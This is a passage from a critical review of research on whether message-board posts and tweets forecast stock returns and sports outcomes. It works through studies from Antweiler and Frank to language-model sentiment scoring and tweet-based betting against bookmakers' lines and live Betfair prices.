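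An earlier version, a working paper that Antweiler and Frank dated January 2002, describes the method in detail. They labelled 1,000 messages by hand as "buy" (25.2 per cent), "sell" (5.5 per cent) or "hold" (69.3 per cent), a group that included irrelevant messages. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on the 1,000 words with the highest information gain. Naive Bayes starts with the odds that any message is a "buy" and updates them for each word:

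new odds = old odds × P(word | buy) / P(word | not buy).

The starting odds that a message is a "buy" are 0.252 / 0.748 = 0.34. If the message contains one word that is three times as common in "buy" messages as in others, and another twice as common, the odds become 0.34 × 3 × 2 = 2.0, a probability of 67 per cent. The classifier had only 55 examples of "sell" messages to learn from.

For each company and day, they combined the labels into a bullishness score:

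bullishness = ln[(1 + buys) / (1 + sells)].

A day with 120 buys and 30 sells scores ln(121/31) = 1.36, and a day with two buys and no sells scores ln 3 = 1.10. A simple balance, (buys − sells) / (buys + sells), would give the first day 0.6 and the second the maximum of 1, even though two messages are very little evidence.

The messages were poor at forecasting returns. In most of the working paper's daily tests they didn't help, and the published version describes the effect as statistically significant but economically small. According to Hal Varian's *New York Times* column on the published paper, quoted in Investment Executive's *Good stock advice or online noise?*, the number of messages weakly predicted the next day's return, but the effect reversed the day after. The people posting were also persistently optimistic. The internet index fell by more than 40 per cent during the year,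 yet messages about its companies remained more bullish than those about the Dow companies.

Forecasts of volume and volatility were better. When the number of messages about a company rose by one standard deviation, trading in its shares was 0.16 standard deviations higher the next day, and volatility rose too. Volatile days tend to come in runs, so Antweiler and Frank controlled for the previous two days' volatility. They also controlled for *Wall Street Journal* coverage. When they tried two standard volatility models, the messages still predicted part of what those models left unexplained. However, they ran these tests on the same year of data they used to fit the models.

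The messages had the strongest effect on trades below $100,000, which suggests that they reflected the activity of small traders. Over 15-minute periods, trading predicted messages better than messages predicted trading. People apparently bought shares and then went online to recommend them.

*Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns* (Antweiler and Frank, 2002) uses more than 35 million Yahoo messages from 1999 to 2001. Shares in the most discussed companies were unusually volatile and later had unusually poor returns, even after adjusting for company size, recent price trends and several other factors.

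### A daily score for each company

Before their work on the market-wide sentiment strategy, Cookson, Lu and colleagues studied individual companies. *The Social Signal* (2023) compared posts on Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha from 2012 to 2021. It covered the 1,500 companies that StockTwits users discussed most, and included only days on which a company had at least ten StockTwits messages. This left about 815,000 company-days.

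For StockTwits, they kept messages that mentioned exactly one company and dropped users who posted more than 1,000 messages in a day. Each day ran from one 4 pm market close to the next, so every post came before the return it was supposed to forecast. They calculated two numbers for each company:

attention = messages about the company / all messages on the platform

sentiment = average score of the company's messages, from −1 to 1.

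The outcome was the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the market's. If a share rises by 3 per cent on a day when the market rises by 1 per cent, its abnormal return is 2 per cent. The regression was

tomorrow's abnormal return = β₁ × attention + β₂ × sentiment + β₃ × attention × sentiment + controls + company effect + date effect.

The company effect accounts for shares that do well or badly throughout the period, and the date effect accounts for anything that moves all the companies at once. The controls include the amount and tone of news coverage, company announcements, Google searches, earlier returns and volatility, and the previous ten days of attention and sentiment.

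### Shared attention, separate opinions

People on different platforms tended to discuss the same companies on the same days, but they didn't share the same opinions of them.

| | Attention | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, StockTwits and Twitter | 0.595 | 0.125 |
| Correlation, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha | 0.398 | 0.038 |
| Common component, three platforms | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Common component, five groups of StockTwits users | 84.3% | 27.6% |

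The last two rows come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several series that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. If k series all have the same correlation r with one another, that combination accounts for a share

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. Three unrelated series would give 33.3 per cent, so 38.8 per cent for sentiment is barely above the minimum. It corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.08, compared with 0.5 for attention.

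The platforms' sentiment scores came from different software, which could have created the disagreement, so Cookson and colleagues compared five groups of StockTwits users, such as professionals and novices, whose messages were all scored by the same software. The minimum for five groups is 20 per cent, and sentiment reached only 27.6 per cent. Most of the disagreement within StockTwits must therefore come from the users. A sentiment result from one platform may not hold on another.

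The common components of sentiment and attention predicted returns in opposite directions. When sentiment was one standard deviation higher, the next day's abnormal return was 0.061 percentage points higher. When attention was one standard deviation higher, the return was 0.13 points lower. A one standard deviation improvement in the tone of Dow Jones news coverage was associated with a return 0.08 points higher. Cookson and colleagues calculated the common components from all ten years of data, which a forecaster would not have had at the time, but the results were almost the same when they used only the previous year's data.

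Attention on StockTwits predicted lower returns, but attention on Twitter had almost no relationship with returns on its own. Both sentiment and attention were more informative for small companies than for large ones.

### News, buying pressure or reaction?

A correlation between posts and returns can arise in three main ways. The posts may contain news about the company that the price doesn't yet reflect. They may accompany a burst of buying that pushes the price up temporarily. Or people may be posting about a price change that has already happened. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

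| Explanation | Returns before the posts | Returns after the posts |
|---|---|---|
| News about the company | No link | Price moves and stays there |
| Temporary buying pressure | No link | Price moves, then reverses |
| Reaction to the price | Clear link | No link |

Researchers separate the first two by following the price for several weeks. They detect the third with a placebo test, which checks whether today's posts "predict" last week's returns. Posts can't cause earlier price changes, so a strong link suggests that people are reacting to the price or to the news that moved it. Real data often contain all three.

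Cookson and colleagues followed prices for 20 trading days. The gain after positive sentiment did not reverse, which fits the news explanation. Sentiment also predicted returns around company news, but not when there was no news for a week either side. On days of high attention, returns were about 4 percentage points higher, but about 1.5 points of that gain disappeared over the next few weeks. Small investors also bought heavily on those days. The researchers conclude that the price had overshot.

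The attention result has another possible explanation. Shares that jump one day often fall back a little the next, whether or not anyone posts about them. The paper's listed controls include returns up to the day before the posts, but not the return on the day of the posts. High attention may therefore partly reflect a price jump that day.

Two studies of Seeking Alpha, where investors publish long articles, used the same list of positive and negative financial words but reached different conclusions. Chen, De and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), found that the share of negative words in articles and comments about a company predicted its returns over periods from one month to three years. They suggest that the writers had information the price did not yet fully reflect. Lachana and Schröder (2025), in *Investor sentiment and stock returns*, used articles about the market as a whole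 from 2006 to 2020. Their tone predicted market returns over the next few days, but much of the price change then reversed, so Lachana and Schröder attribute the effect mainly to mood. The findings are compatible, since an individual investor is more likely to know something new about a small company than about the whole stock market.

Lachana and Schröder also found that articles published during trading hours were more strongly related to returns than those published when the market was closed. This is consistent with the mood being short-lived. It also makes the forecast harder to use, because much of the effect may be over before a trader has collected and scored the day's articles.

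Reversals can be even faster on message boards. *Measuring Effects on Stock Returns of Sentiment Indexes* describes an index that was positively related to returns on the same day and negatively related to them the next day. The index would look useful to a researcher who checked only same-day returns, but a trader who bought that evening after a high reading would have tended to lose money.

### What a small daily return is worth

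The sentiment effect in *The Social Signal* is too small for most traders to profit from. Suppose a trader buys $10,000 of a company's shares at the close whenever its sentiment is one standard deviation above average, and sells them at the next close. The expected gain, beyond whatever the market does, is

$10,000 × 0.00061 = $6.10.

But the price for buying a share is always slightly higher than the price for selling it. If the trader pays $20.01 a share and could sell at $19.99, the 2-cent difference is 0.1 per cent of the price, or $10 on this trade. The expected result is then a loss of $3.90. Over 250 such trades, a gain of $1,525 before costs becomes a loss of $975.

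The strategy breaks even when the gap between the two prices is 0.061 per cent, or about 1.2 cents on a $20 share. The gap is often smaller for the largest companies, but so are their sentiment effects. The trader also has to offset market movements, for instance by betting against an index, which adds to the cost. Holding the shares for longer wouldn't help much, because the gain stopped growing after the first day or so. The forecast might still help someone who had already decided to buy and was only choosing the day, since they would pay the trading cost anyway.

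The attention effect is twice as large, but profiting from it means betting against heavily discussed companies, many of them small. Traders do this by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. The lender charges a fee, and the losses can be very large if the price rises.

### Longer messages

On 8 May 2019, StockTwits raised its message limit from 140 to 1,000 characters. Cookson and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment. If posts contain real information, more room to explain should make sentiment more informative on StockTwits, but not on Twitter or Seeking Alpha.

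In the year before the change, a one standard deviation rise in StockTwits sentiment was associated with a 0.03 percentage point higher return the next day. In the year after, the effect was 0.07 percentage points larger. The increase was almost 0.14 percentage points for companies whose messages that day were in the longest quarter. The effect did not change on the other two platforms.

Longer messages may simply be easier for software to classify. To check this, the researchers used only messages that their writers had marked as bullish or bearish. The increase was similar, but with fewer messages it was no longer statistically significant. Self-described professionals, whose messages were the most informative, also lengthened theirs more than other users did. The higher limit may therefore have helped mainly by letting better-informed people say more.

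### GameStop and WallStreetBets

WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, became famous in January 2021 during a "short squeeze" in the shares of GameStop, a video game retailer. Many professional investors had sold the shares short. As small investors bought and the price rose, short sellers had to buy shares back to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further.

Cookson and colleagues compared the 11 months before that January with the 11 months after it. Before the squeeze, a one standard deviation rise in sentiment across their three platforms was associated with a next-day return 0.111 percentage points higher. Afterwards the effect was 0.125 points lower, or slightly below zero. A model fitted to 2020 data would therefore have been useless for predicting returns in most of 2021.

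They traced the decline to people who had joined StockTwits since the start of 2020, when lockdowns and free trading apps brought in many new investors. These users' monthly mentions of "short squeeze" rose from about 4,300 to more than 17,000, and their sentiment stopped predicting returns. The effect for established users did not change, although it was too imprecise to be statistically significant in this period. The evidence that the two groups differed is also fairly weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

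Posts on WallStreetBets may themselves move the prices they seem to forecast. Suppose a popular post claims that a $20 share is worth $30. Readers buy, the price reaches $23 the next day, and it falls back to $20 once they stop buying. Judged by the next-day return, the post looks like a good forecast, although it contained no information about the company. To profit, a trader would have had to know which of the day's many posts would become popular, and to sell before the other readers did.

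Votes and replies are hard to use in forecasts because most of them arrive after a message is posted. Antweiler and Frank decided against giving more weight to messages that other users had quoted, since nobody could know at the time of posting how often a message would be quoted. Kilian and Kleffmann used each post's votes in some of their daily scores for GameStop, AMC and Nokia. Archived vote totals can include votes cast after the price had moved, which would leak later information into the forecast.

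For 2018 to 2021, Cookson and colleagues found no relationship between WallStreetBets sentiment and next-day returns, but more attention went with higher returns. Across the other three platforms, more attention went with lower returns. The WallStreetBets result could mean that readers kept buying the day after a share became popular, or that users talked about shares that were already rising. A 2021 study by Daniel Bradley and others found that the forum's longer "due diligence" reports, in which users set out the case for a share, predicted returns before the GameStop squeeze, but much less well afterwards.

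An outage at a popular trading app would be a better test of whether posts move prices, because people could keep posting but many of them couldn't buy. If the posts still predicted returns during the outage, they would probably contain information about the company.

### Scoring posts with language models

Several recent studies have tested whether scoring posts with a language model instead of a word list improves forecasts. The main difficulty is leakage from training data. Kilian and Kleffmann used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, released in 2025, to score posts from November 2020 to May 2022. By 2025 there were many accounts online of what had happened to GameStop, and training on them could have influenced the model's scores. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cites the argument that a language model is suitable for prediction only if its training data exclude the test period, and notes that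 developers rarely disclose enough to check this.

Even with this possible advantage, the scores barely separated days before a rise from days before a fall. The only significant relationship with the next day's return was for AMC, and it was negative. Kilian and Kleffmann did not adjust for having tested several scores on three companies, so this could be chance. Their combined score for each post was

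(sentiment + bullishness) × relevance × (1 − sarcasm) × ln(1 + votes).

Adding the sentiment and bullishness scores together loses much of the benefit of measuring them separately. A post by a user who is furious with short sellers and intends to buy might score −0.8 for sentiment and +0.8 for bullishness, which add up to zero.

Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), in *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, tested whether tools that read posts more accurately also produce better forecasts. They collected 70,500 posts from X about companies whose shareholders had sued them between 2002 and 2025, and scored the posts with five tools, one of which was a language model, Claude Haiku. They compared the scores with one person's labels for 400 posts, then with the companies' abnormal returns. Higher scores mean more negative posts, so a useful score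 should correlate negatively with returns.

| Tool | Agreement with human (kappa) | Same-day return | Next-day return | Next-day return, three labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.74 | −0.082 | −0.038 | −0.023 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | 0.45 | −0.076 | −0.027 | −0.006 |
| Financial word list | 0.21 | −0.056 | −0.026 | −0.006 |
| VADER | 0.17 | −0.045 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| FinBERT | 0.08 | −0.053 | −0.029 | −0.047 |

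Claude Haiku agreed most closely with the human reader, and its graded scores had the strongest correlation with returns on both days. In the last column, which uses only the labels positive, neutral and negative, FinBERT had the strongest correlation, although its agreement with the human reader was hardly better than chance. These differences may not mean much, because each correlation in that column has a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 and the tools' samples covered different days. Even the strongest next-day correlation, −0.047, corresponds to about 0.2 per cent of the variation in returns.

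The posts also failed the placebo test, because their sentiment was related to returns on earlier days. The strongest correlation with returns, −0.261, came from news organisations' accounts. These results suggest that many of the posts reported bad news that had already affected the price. Counting posts was even less useful, because 17.6 per cent were spam and thousands more were advertisements from law firms seeking clients. For lawsuits from 2025, the number of posts had no significant relationship with the size of the company's worst daily fall.

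Leakage is possible here too. About 63 per cent of the posts concerned lawsuits from 2002 to 2021, before the first Claude Haiku existed, so its training data could have included information about which companies had collapsed. Aravinthakshan and colleagues measured correlations, not trading profits, but the next-day correlations are so weak that trading costs would probably exceed any gain.

Some researchers have dealt with leakage more directly, though with news instead of posts. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes language models trained only on text from before a fixed date. The researchers asked such models whether each of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good or bad for the company's share price, and the answers still predicted the next day's returns. Leakage therefore can't fully explain language models' success with news. This result may not extend to investors' posts, many of which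 repeat news that is already public.

Another option is to test a model on events after its training ended. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) used news from June 2024 to January 2026, while LLaMA-3's original training data end in 2023. LLaMA-3's scores predicted next-day returns, unlike those from a financial word list. But the reported figures are hard to reconcile. The R² was 0.052 for LLaMA-3 and 0.006 for the word list, so on the same data LLaMA-3's typical error should be about 2 per cent smaller. The reported errors, 3.71 and 4.92, differ by 25 per cent.

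## Sports before the match: tweets against the bookmaker's line

Bookmakers start from an expert estimate of each team's chances and adjust their odds as bets come in. As with share prices, tweets are useful only if they contain information the odds don't already reflect. To profit, a bettor must also gain enough from that information to cover the bookmaker's commission.

### The point spread and the break-even rate

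The most popular bet in American football is on the point spread, a handicap that bookmakers add to the home team's score. They choose it so that both teams attract about the same amount of money. Suppose the New York Giants host the New York Jets with a spread of −4. A bet on the Giants wins if they win by more than four points, and loses if they win by fewer than four, tie or lose. If they win by exactly four, the bookmaker returns the stakes. Bookmakers also set an over/under line, and bettors bet on whether the two teams' combined score will be above or below it.

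At the usual American odds, a bettor risks $110 to win $100. A bettor who is right with probability p breaks even when

100p = 110(1 − p), so p = 110/210 = 52.4 per cent.

A bookmaker who takes $110 on each team collects $220, pays the winning bettor $210 and keeps $10 whichever team wins. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.55 × $100 − 0.45 × $110 = $5.50 on each $110 bet, or 5 per cent.

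Hong and Skiena (2010), in *The Wisdom of Bookies?*, point out that a spread designed to balance the bets predicts how people will bet, which may differ from how the game will go. If supporters' enthusiasm pushes the spread too far in one direction, a bettor could use tweets to measure that enthusiasm and bet on the other side.

### Three NFL seasons

Sinha and colleagues tested tweets against both lines, using a 10 per cent sample of Twitter from the 2010 to 2012 seasons. They matched tweets to teams with hand-made lists of hashtags, 13 for the Giants (including #nygiants and #gmen) and ten for the Jets. They discarded any tweet with hashtags for more than one team.

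They forecast weeks 4 to 16 of the 2012 season one week at a time. To forecast week 10, for example, they trained a logistic regression on the two earlier seasons and the first seven weeks of 2012, then used weeks 8 and 9 to choose the strength of the regularisation penalty. They left out the final week, when teams that have already qualified or been eliminated often play unusually. This is one of the cleaner tests in the field because every forecast relied only on earlier games.

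One set of features was the unigram counts for each team, and another was game statistics such as average points scored, interceptions and the spread itself. The two were combined using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the word counts and a weighted sum of the statistics that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second such pair, and so on. This reduces thousands of word counts to a handful of features. But the method keeps what the words and the statistics have in common, so it may discard the information found only in the tweets, which is what a bettor needs.

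The simplest feature was the change in a team's tweet volume since its previous game, counted in full steps of 500 tweets. A team whose volume falls from 2,000 tweets to 1,200 scores −1, because the drop of 800 contains one full step.

The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Features | Outright winner | Against the spread | Over/under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point spread alone | 60.6 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
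| All game statistics | 63.0 | 47.6 | 51.0 |
| Tweet unigrams | 52.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 |
| Unigrams and statistics, four components | 50.5 | 51.9 | 44.2 |
| Change in tweet volume | 51.0 | 55.3 | 52.4 |
| Feature set chosen week by week | 63.8 | 52.0 | 44.1 |

The unigrams did worse than a coin toss against the spread. The volume feature was right 55.3 per cent of the time, above the 52.4 per cent a bettor needed to break even, but the difference could be due to chance. Almost all the percentages above the last row of the table correspond to whole numbers of correct forecasts out of 208 games, so the volume feature was right 115 times, compared with the 109 needed to break even. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.9-point gap. A bettor with just enough skill to break even would get 115 or more right about 22 per cent of the time.

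In the feature's favour, Sinha and colleagues chose steps of 500 using the 2011 season, so they did not pick the setting for its 2012 score. But they also tried ten versions that measured the change as a percentage of earlier volume, and these averaged 49.9 per cent against the spread, ranging from 45.2 to 54.3. If a jump in tweets helped to predict who would beat the spread, it is hard to see why expressing the jump as a percentage should remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues don't say whether a jump counted for or against a team.

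Some combinations of features did better still, reaching 57.2 per cent against the spread and 58.2 per cent on the over/under. Sinha and colleagues label these results as the best in hindsight, and the results have the same multiple-comparisons problem as the Premier League bigram study. The last row of the table reports a test closer to what a bettor could have done. For each week from the fifth onwards, Sinha and colleagues used the feature set that had been most accurate over the previous two weeks. This got 92 of 177 games right against the spread, just short of break-even.

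Two weeks contain only about 30 games, which gives a standard error of 9 percentage points, so luck largely determined which feature set did best. The over/under result shows how much noise there was. The same procedure was right only 44.1 per cent of the time, so someone who always bet against it would have been right 55.9 per cent of the time, more often than the volume feature.

### Sixty per cent on 30 games a year

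Hong and Skiena had reported a much higher success rate three years earlier. They used software that counts positive and negative words appearing near each team's name, and calculated how favourable the coverage was to team A in a game against team B. Their formula simplifies to

(positive A + negative B) / (all positive and negative words for both teams).

If A has 60 positive and 20 negative words, and B has 50 and 30, A's score is (60 + 30) / 160 = 0.56.

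They then fitted a regression that used these scores to predict the point spread rather than the result. They bet only when their predicted spread was far from the bookmakers', which happened in roughly 30 games a year. From 2006 to 2009, these bets won about 60 per cent of the time.

With about 120 bets, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a 60 per cent win rate is 1.7 standard errors above break-even. Sinha and colleagues raise the more serious objection that Hong and Skiena's main evaluation was in-sample, using games that had also been used to build the strategy. Hong and Skiena did keep 2009 for checking and report consistent results, but one season provides only about 30 bets. They also found that sentiment worked well in the second half of the season but no better than ordinary statistics in the first, and splitting the season gave them another chance to find a good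 result by luck.

The study provides little evidence about Twitter. Its tweets covered only the first 15 weeks of 2009, so the 60 per cent figure is based mainly on newspapers and blogs. The tone of the tweets also had a correlation of 0.51 with the tone of national newspapers, which are available to bookmakers.

### Fewer winners, larger payouts

Against the spread every winning bet pays the same, so accuracy and profit go together. They can part company when people bet on the outright winner, because the odds differ. In American notation, −220 means that a bettor risks $220 to win $100, and +550 means that a bettor risks $100 to win $550. Schumaker, Jarmoszko and Labedz, in *Predicting Wins and Spread in the Premier League Using a Sentiment Analysis*, illustrate this with Arsenal at −220 and Swansea at +550. Suppose two people each bet $100 on ten matches with those odds:

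- One backs the favourite every time and is right in seven matches. The profit is 7 × $45.45 − 3 × $100 = $18.
- The other backs the outsider every time and is right in two. The profit is 2 × $550 − 8 × $100 = $300.

The second bettor makes far more money despite being right far less often. But with one winner instead of two, that bettor would have lost $350, so a short run of long-odds bets is weak evidence of skill.

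Schumaker and colleagues studied 122 Premier League matches from the last three months of the 2013–14 season. They collected tweets with one hashtag per club from the 96 hours before each match. OpinionFinder, which the Dow Jones mood study also used, labelled each tweet as positive or negative and as subjective or objective. Each of their eight models compared the two clubs' shares of one kind of tweet and bet $100 on one club. Before Manchester United played Liverpool in March 2014, for example, 83.9 per cent of United's tweets were positive, compared with 69.5 per cent of Liverpool's, so the model based on positive tweets bet on United, but Liverpool won.

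| Bet on | Right | Profit | Profit per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 80 of 122 | $1,888 | $15.47 |
| Club with the larger share of objective tweets | 61 of 122 | $2,705 | $22.17 |
| Club with the smaller share of negative tweets | 57 of 122 | $2,615 | $21.43 |
| Club with the larger share of subjective tweets | 44 of 116 | −$196 | −$1.69 |
| All eight sentiment models together | 423 of 931 | $13,807 | $14.83 |

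Schumaker and colleagues conclude that sentiment was better than the odds at finding profitable outsiders. Betting with the best model made $817 more than betting on the favourites, but two extra winners at odds of about +310 would account for the difference. Across all eight models, bets made slightly less on average than bets on the favourites.

The profit from backing favourites is suspicious. Backing every favourite normally loses money because of the bookmaker's margin, but here it made 15 per cent. The results of the best and worst sentiment models may help explain this. Every tweet in the comparison was either objective or subjective, so the club with the larger objective share always had the smaller subjective share, and the two models backed opposite clubs in 116 matches. Betting on both clubs should lose money on average, and both bets lose when the match is drawn, yet these two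 models together made $2,509.

The likely explanation is a shortage of draws. About a quarter of Premier League matches usually end in a draw, and bookmakers allow for this in their odds. Schumaker and colleagues count only six draws in the 122 matches, while the scores of the two opposite models imply between 11 and 17. On either count, bets on either club to win paid unusually well that spring, regardless of what supporters tweeted.

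They reported a higher profit, $3,011, from a model that compared each club's positive tweets with its own average. But that average covered the whole three months, including matches still to come, which is leakage. Their worked example also doesn't seem to match their own totals. They calculate that Liverpool had eight times its usual number of positive tweets before the United match, so this model picked the right winner. Their totals give Liverpool 62,228 positive tweets over 12 matches, or about 5,200 a match, and only 3,501 before this one, which would be a drop of about a third.

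### Changes in tone

In a later paper, *Using Financial Analysis Techniques on Twitter Sentiment to Improve NFL Predictions*, Schumaker, Brown and colleagues avoided this leakage by comparing two periods before the same game. They used 4.5 million tweets about the 256 games of the 2015 NFL regular season. They measured how positive each team's tweets were over the last 96 hours and the last 24, and backed the team with the larger improvement, or "swing". Before the season's opening game, the Pittsburgh Steelers had a swing of 5 per cent and the New England Patriots 21 per cent, so the model backed the Patriots, who won. To limit the influence of prolific users, the researchers counted only one tweet per person in each period.

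The swing model picked the winner in 150 games (58.6 per cent), and the favourite won in 153 (59.8 per cent). Yet $100 bets on the swing model's picks gained an average of $14.84, while bets on the favourites lost $12.21. All the profit came from the 117 games in which the model picked the underdog.

This is better evidence than the Premier League result. Underdogs won 40 per cent of all games that season but 49 per cent of those the swing model chose, and 117 games chosen at random would do that well only about 1 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that all underdogs were equally likely to win, and the model may have picked more of those with shorter odds. Favourites also had a poor year. Two cruder sentiment models, which were right in only 50.0 and 53.5 per cent of games, made money on underdogs too, so some of the profit probably came from the season rather than the tweets.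 Testing the same rule on the 2016 season would have been far more informative than further analysis of 2015.

### Tweets that state a prediction

Supporters' tone is an indirect clue to the result, because people can sound cheerful about a match they expect to lose. *The triumphs and tragedies of fandom* (Kollrack, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) studied NFL tweets from 2011 to 2014 and found that the tone just before a game was positive for both the eventual winners and losers. The tone of the two sides' tweets diverged only after half-time. Teams that won more often had slightly happier tweets, but the relationship was weak.

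UzZaman, Blanco and Matthews (2012), in *TwitterPaul*, therefore looked for tweets that make an explicit prediction. They named their system after Paul the Octopus, who became famous for "predicting" eight results at the 2010 football World Cup, and tested it on that tournament's 64 matches. They wrote a grammar of typical phrases to separate strong predictions ("i predict Portugal will win for sure") from expressions of support ("i want brazil to win"), questions, conditions and reports of other people's predictions. One pattern is a team's name followed by up to two other words, then a phrase such as "will" or "going to", then a word such as "win", which matches "Spain is going to win".

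From 16 million tweets they extracted 538,000 mentions of these kinds, including about 150,000 strong predictions. In a sample they checked by hand, 88.6 per cent of the strong predictions and 40.8 per cent of the weaker ones were correctly labelled. In one error, the grammar recorded "Alemania 2-0 Australia" as a 2–0 win for Australia because it did not recognise the Spanish name for Germany.

A team's forecast was its share of the predictions, with predicted draws split equally between the two teams. The result counted as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat. The last column shows the profit from betting $10 on each match's more likely winner.

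| Forecast | RMSE | Profit on $640 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | 0.396 | $6.90 |
| Strong predictions | 0.420 | −$48.40 |
| FIFA rankings | 0.422 | −$2.30 |
| Counting team names | 0.432 | −$93.30 |
| Support tweets | 0.442 | $56.90 |
| 50 per cent for each team | 0.442 | −$126.80 |

The strong predictions gave better forecasts than the much larger count of team names, so the content of the tweets was useful. UzZaman and colleagues conclude that their system came close to the betting odds, but a formula that uses only the world rankings did almost as well. It gives a team ranked second an 8 / (2 + 8) = 80 per cent chance against a team ranked eighth. The strong predictions closed about 48 per cent of the gap between the 50–50 forecast and the odds, and the rankings closed 44 per cent.

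Giving more weight to users with a longer history of predictions lowered the RMSE to 0.413, which was still worse than the odds. Most users had little history, since about 94,000 people made only one prediction and just 31 made 50. The profits are even less reliable. Support tweets made the most money despite having nearly the worst RMSE, because they happened to favour a few outsiders who won.

### Later tests against the odds

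None of the later studies shows convincingly that posts written before a match improve on the closing odds, the last available before it starts. Schumaker and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Godin and others that combined tweets with match statistics for the 2013–14 Premier League and reported a theoretical profit of 30 per cent over half a season. Its methods were right in 52 to 68 per cent of matches, compared with 67 per cent for the bookmakers' favourites and 60 per cent for BBC pundits. The best of its many methods was one point more accurate than the favourites, a difference that one or two matches in a hundred could reverse.

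Le, Ferrara and Flammini (2015), in *On predictability of rare events leveraging social media*, concentrated on matches with one very unlikely result, reasoning that bookmakers find those hardest to price. They selected matches for which

(longest odds − 1) / (shortest odds − 1)

was above 5. With decimal odds of 2, 7 and 11 for the three results, this ratio is (11 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 10. They had 56 such matches, from the 2014 World Cup, four European leagues and the Champions League.

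One study was based on the expectation that the favourite's supporters would sound happier in their tweets than the underdog's, and that the absence of such a gap would warn of an upset. Between an hour and half an hour before kick-off, there was a clear gap in 22 of the 37 matches that the favourite won, but in only 5 of the 19 upsets. Betting with a classifier that used the gaps from the last six hours before kick-off made a profit of 8.57 per cent in cross-validation.

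The profit on 56 bets of $1 was $4.80. When the classifier expected an upset, Le and colleagues put 50 cents on the draw and 50 cents on the underdog, so a single underdog winning at decimal odds of 10 would return $5. To check whether a few long odds had produced the profit, they shuffled the odds among the matches and still made 8.43 per cent. This makes one lucky long shot a less likely explanation. But because the forecasts were about as profitable at shuffled odds as at the real ones, there is no sign that they picked out matches the bookmakers had priced wrongly.

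Le and colleagues also tried several ways of dividing the six hours, and most of the classifiers in a standard software library, and kept what worked best on these same 56 matches. Another weakness is that they used the p-value of the difference in tone, which shrinks as the number of tweets grows even if the difference stays the same. So the classifier may have learned partly from how popular the teams were.

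### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the most careful recent comparison with closing odds, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, with and without web search. They did not use social media text as such. They stored every forecast before kick-off, so the results could not have been in the models' training data.

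They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. A forecast of 50, 30 and 20 per cent scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 if the home team wins. Lower scores are better, and giving each result one chance in three always scores 0.667. Forecasting two hours before kick-off, the best model with web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds with the bookmakers' margin removed.

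A general-purpose language model matched the betting market, which few of the specialised systems built on tweets had managed. Its lead of 0.001 is negligible, however, and it was the best of seven models. The models could also look up the odds. With web search, their explanations mentioned odds or betting markets 60 percentage points more often than without it, and a model that copied the odds would have scored about as well as Gemini. Search improved the average score a day before kick-off from 0.535 to 0.512, but Schröder and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from odds, injury news or anything supporters had written. To isolate the value of social media, researchers would have to give the same model the closing odds alone, then the odds with supporters' posts, and compare its scores over several hundred matches.

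## Sports during the match: tweets against live betting prices

Tweets sent before kick-off have added little predictive information beyond the betting odds. People have far more to react to during a match. When a missed chance, a limping striker or a goal changes both teams' prospects, thousands of people comment at once, but live betting prices also adjust within seconds.

### Betting exchanges

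On a betting exchange such as Betfair, customers bet against one another instead of against a bookmaker. One person "backs" a team, betting that it will win, and another "lays" it, betting that it won't. The exchange earns a small fee from customers' winnings (*XGBoost Learning of Dynamic Wager Placement for In-Play Betting*, 2024).

Suppose the best available odds on Everton are 2.50 to back and 2.54 to lay. Someone who backs Everton with £10 makes £15 if they win and loses £10 if they don't. Someone who lays a £10 bet at 2.54 keeps the £10 if Everton draw or lose, and pays out £15.40 if they win. With B for the back price and L for the lay price, the implied probability of an Everton win is

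(1/B + 1/L) / 2 = (0.400 + 0.394) / 2 = 0.397,

or 39.7 per cent. This is the midpoint between what backers and layers are willing to accept.

### Adding tweets to the price

Brown and colleagues matched their 13.8 million tweets with Betfair prices for every second of 372 Premier League matches in 2013–14. A team's total word-list score for the second was positive 20.9 per cent of the time, and more than half of the time there were no tweets at all. They then estimated

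result = β₀ + β₁ × price + β₂ × tone,

where the result is 1 if the team went on to win and 0 if it didn't, the price is the implied probability in that second, and tone is 1 if the total score was positive and 0 otherwise. If the price already contained everything useful, β₀ would be 0, β₁ would be 1 and β₂ would be 0. A positive β₂ means that teams with positive tweets won more often than other teams at the same price.

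Testing tweets against live betting prices is much stricter than testing whether they predict the winner. Tweets about a team that is 3–0 up are bound to predict that it will win, but the price already reflects the score.

Brown and colleagues estimated β₁ at 1.025, close to the ideal, and β₂ at 0.0339. They describe the teams with positive tweets as "3.39% more likely to win", but the increase is 3.39 percentage points, because the regression adds β₂ directly to the probability. At a price of 40 per cent, the regression gives a team a 44.4 per cent chance of winning with positive tone and 41.0 per cent without it. The table shows this and their other main estimates in percentage points.

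| Twitter measure | Period | Extra chance of winning | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tweet about the team | Whole match | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Positive total tone | Whole match | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| One random tweet positive | Whole match | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Any tweet about the team | Up to 5 seconds after an event | 4.3 | 2.2 |
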